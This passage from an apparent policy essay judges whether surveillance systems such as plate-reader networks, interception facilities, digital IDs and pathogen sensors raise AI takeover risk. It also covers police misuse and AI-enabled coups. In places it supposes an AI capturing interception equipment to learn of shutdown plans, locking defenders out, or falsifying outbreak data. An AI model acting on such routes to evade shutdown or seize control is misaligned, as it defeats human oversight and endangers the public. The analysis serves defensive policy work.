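A lawful-interception facility probably fails the test. Intruders have captured such equipment before, and an AI could use it to learn about a shutdown while people were still planning it. Wiretaps might help the police find people working for an AI, but they would rarely reveal the AI itself. This assumes the defenders would organize over ordinary telephone networks. If they had a separate, trusted system, g would be much smaller and the facility might pass. Since the law often requires carriers to have these facilities, carriers can usually choose only how to limit them, for example by keeping an independent list of court orders, which Vodafone Greece lacked.

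The verdict on a national digital identity depends on its design. A central service that has to approve every login probably fails, because an AI that captured it could lock defenders out. A wallet that works offline would give an AI less power over defenders, and it might pass if its identity checks kept AI systems from renting computers. The checks would do so only if an AI could not easily pay or trick people into passing them on its behalf. If it could, b would be close to zero, and even a well-designed wallet could add some risk through the issuers' signing keys.

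Pathogen sensors are the easiest surveillance system to justify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) recommends building infrastructure to identify and track new pathogens. An AI that took control of a wastewater monitoring network could hide an outbreak, but the network would give it little help in finding particular people. This judgment assumes that hospitals would keep testing patients independently. If health officials relied on the sensors alone, an AI that falsified the results could give a disease several more weeks to spread.

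### Crime, privacy and very small chances

The formula leaves out the reasons most towns buy cameras. The criminologists Mourtgos and Adams, both former police officers, describe in City Journal what they believe is the first evaluation of fixed plate reader networks. They compared 216 police agencies that had installed the cameras with about 1,800 others. In the year after installation, vehicle thefts fell by about 11 per cent relative to the other agencies, while other property crime did not fall as much. At that rate, a town with 500 car thefts a year would have about 55 fewer.

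The evidence that the cameras help solve crimes is weaker. Police solved about 16 per cent more vehicle thefts after installation, but the increase began in the months before the cameras went live, probably because some departments bought them as part of a broader effort against car theft. The cameras did not detectably increase the return of stolen cars, though owners who recovered their cars typically got them back about six hours sooner. The Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) found no corresponding rise in the share of crimes Atlanta's police solved. Data from one city, with no comparison group, cannot show what would have happened without the cameras, but they are a reason to doubt that a larger network always solves more crimes.

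An AI takeover would be so much worse than car theft that the two are hard to compare. If a takeover killed everyone, a one-in-100,000 increase in its probability would amount to about 80,000 expected deaths, which would outweigh any reduction in theft from a town's cameras. But a buyer could get that increase by slightly changing a guess about g, or an equally large benefit by slightly changing a guess about b. When both sides of the test are this small and uncertain, it makes more sense to base the decision on crime, cost and privacy. The test is more useful for a national network or registry, where capture could plausibly affect whether a takeover succeeds.

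Police officers have already misused license plate readers many times. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found nearly 50 cases in which officers were charged or accused, many involving partners, former partners or relatives. *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) counts more than 140 examples, but it also includes wrongful stops. Neither count measures how common misuse is, because both leave out undetected cases.

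Search logs meant to expose misuse can be nearly useless. Officers in one Missouri city gave a one-word reason for 85 per cent of their searches and tied fewer than 3 per cent to a criminal case, according to Mourtgos and Adams. Milwaukee prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective, who had been investigating a colleague's misuse, with running 20 improper searches himself. Mourtgos and Adams recommend mandatory outside audits like the FBI's, after which a police department can lose access to the bureau's databases. Such audits could also catch an AI agent exceeding its permissions, so they might reduce c without reducing b much.

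### Misuse by human rulers

A ruler who wants to abuse a surveillance system usually does not have to capture it, so c is 1. With the camera network's illustrative figures, raising c from 0.4 to 1 increases the added risk from 0.001 to 0.0025, even if a ruler is no more likely than an AI to attempt a takeover and would gain no more from the cameras. An AI takeover would be worse, since a dictatorship in one country may leave the rest of the world free to resist it. But rulers have tried to keep power illegitimately much more often than AIs have tried to take it.

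Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain why AI could make it easier to seize power. People who seize power have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials instead. The paper's main worries are that leaders could deploy AI workforces loyal only to them, developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, similarly warn that a small group within an AI company could use unreleased systems to accumulate power without anyone outside noticing.

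Boaz Barak applies the argument to surveillance in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal post about OpenAI's contract with the American military. About 1 per cent of East Germany's population served as informants for the Stasi, the secret police, which also had full-time staff. Barak fears that AI could give a government an equally large workforce that never leaks or disobeys an illegal order. The AI would not need to be brilliant, nor would it need robots, since the government already has police and soldiers.

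He gives the example of a tax agency that replaces its staff with AI. Its leaders could order audits of their political enemies, and each AI agent might do its audit honestly without any information about why the leaders chose that person. A human auditor who follows the news might notice the pattern. Aligning every agent would therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of abuse, an important difference from the risk of a misaligned AI.

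In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Forecasters who expected a higher number argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. The forecast covers every cause of democratic decline, so it is only weak evidence about surveillance systems. Still, few people think this danger requires an AI that can outwit humanity.

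MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that surveillance could entrench authoritarian governments but could also help identify bioterrorists or a group plotting to seize power. It might expose a coup plot by a group of colonels, but it would be of little use against a president who already controlled the surveillance system.

The two dangers can also combine. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily have other people supervise it without revealing the plot. If the commenter is right, keeping surveillance systems out of a would-be dictator's hands also removes one way for an AI to acquire them.

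Most of these designs protect against both a ruler and an AI, since neither can search records that do not exist. Other protections work less well against rulers. A government that appoints all nine keyholders can order five of them to approve a search, even if they use completely different software. It can also change a retention law. Protection against a ruler therefore requires keyholders whom the ruler cannot dismiss, such as judges or officials chosen by different parties.

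The formula also leaves out the power that a chip registry gives a government over AI developers. Someone who thinks human misuse is the larger danger might still support the registry, but would put more effort into limiting that power.

### Should AI safety organizations work on this?

Civil-liberties groups already campaign to limit license plate readers. The ACLU helps communities cancel plate reader contracts, lobbies lawmakers and recommends deleting records after 48 hours. The Institute for Justice brings lawsuits and argues that police should need a warrant to search the databases. DeFlock tracks contracts that cities have cancelled, suspended or rejected. An AI safety organization that joined these campaigns might add little, especially if it had no members in the towns involved.

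Local reform is clearly possible, since many Flock contracts have been cancelled. The backlash has evidently made both politicians and the company willing to make some changes. In July 2026, Republicans in Congress introduced at least two bills to restrict plate readers. In August, Flock announced that it would require case numbers for searches and make its audit tool mandatory by 1 January 2027.

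The changes may not reduce the danger much. When Flock required officers to give a reason for each search in 2025, the system accepted "hehehe", according to the ACLU. Some police departments have had to unplug or take down cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests to remove them (Hughes, 2026, *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service*). Other cities have replaced Flock with another supplier. National identity and interception systems, which a city council cannot cancel, probably matter more for AI risk.

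Effort spent on cameras also takes people away from other work. Suppose a year of one person's time could raise the chance of either the camera redesign or the original chip registry by one percentage point. Using the earlier figures, that year would reduce the chance of a takeover by about 0.0000075 if spent on the cameras and by 0.000019, or two and a half times as much, if spent on the registry. The real difference may be larger, because the camera example uses a high g and many other people are already working on cameras.

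Leaders in the field do seem to want more work on human misuse. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 attendees of a February 2026 meeting on existential risk. Forty-three wanted more resources for preventing humans from using AI to take over. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AI to take longer to be able to do nearly all jobs. Attendees who wrote memos broadly agreed that the field's main shortage was talent, not money, so a large campaign against cameras would use up scarce talent.

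The survey is weak evidence that this is the right priority. One commenter objected that the organizers had invited people with similar views and promoted memos about AI-enabled human takeover. An organizer replied that attendees' votes had determined which memos became prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Even if the respondents are right that AI-enabled takeovers need more work, they may not want AI safety organizations to campaign about license plate readers.

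Their time would be better spent on work that civil-liberties groups are less equipped to do. They could test whether current AI agents can break into a vendor's system, or they could write contract terms that limit what an agent can change in a registry. They could give a city's lawyers or a civil-liberties group a few days of technical advice instead of running their own campaign. When they propose chip registries or other AI monitoring, they could also make sure the rules do not require data on the general public.

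Barak wants AI companies to track the use of AI for mass surveillance as seriously as they track cyberattacks and biological weapons. They would measure how well models can collect, analyse or de-anonymize people's data in bulk, and build safeguards against it. He notes that the safeguards would not have to be perfect, because mass surveillance involves so many people that a company has many chances to detect it. AI safety researchers already know how to build such tests for other dangers, and the results would be useful whether a police chief, a president or a misaligned AI was misusing the data.
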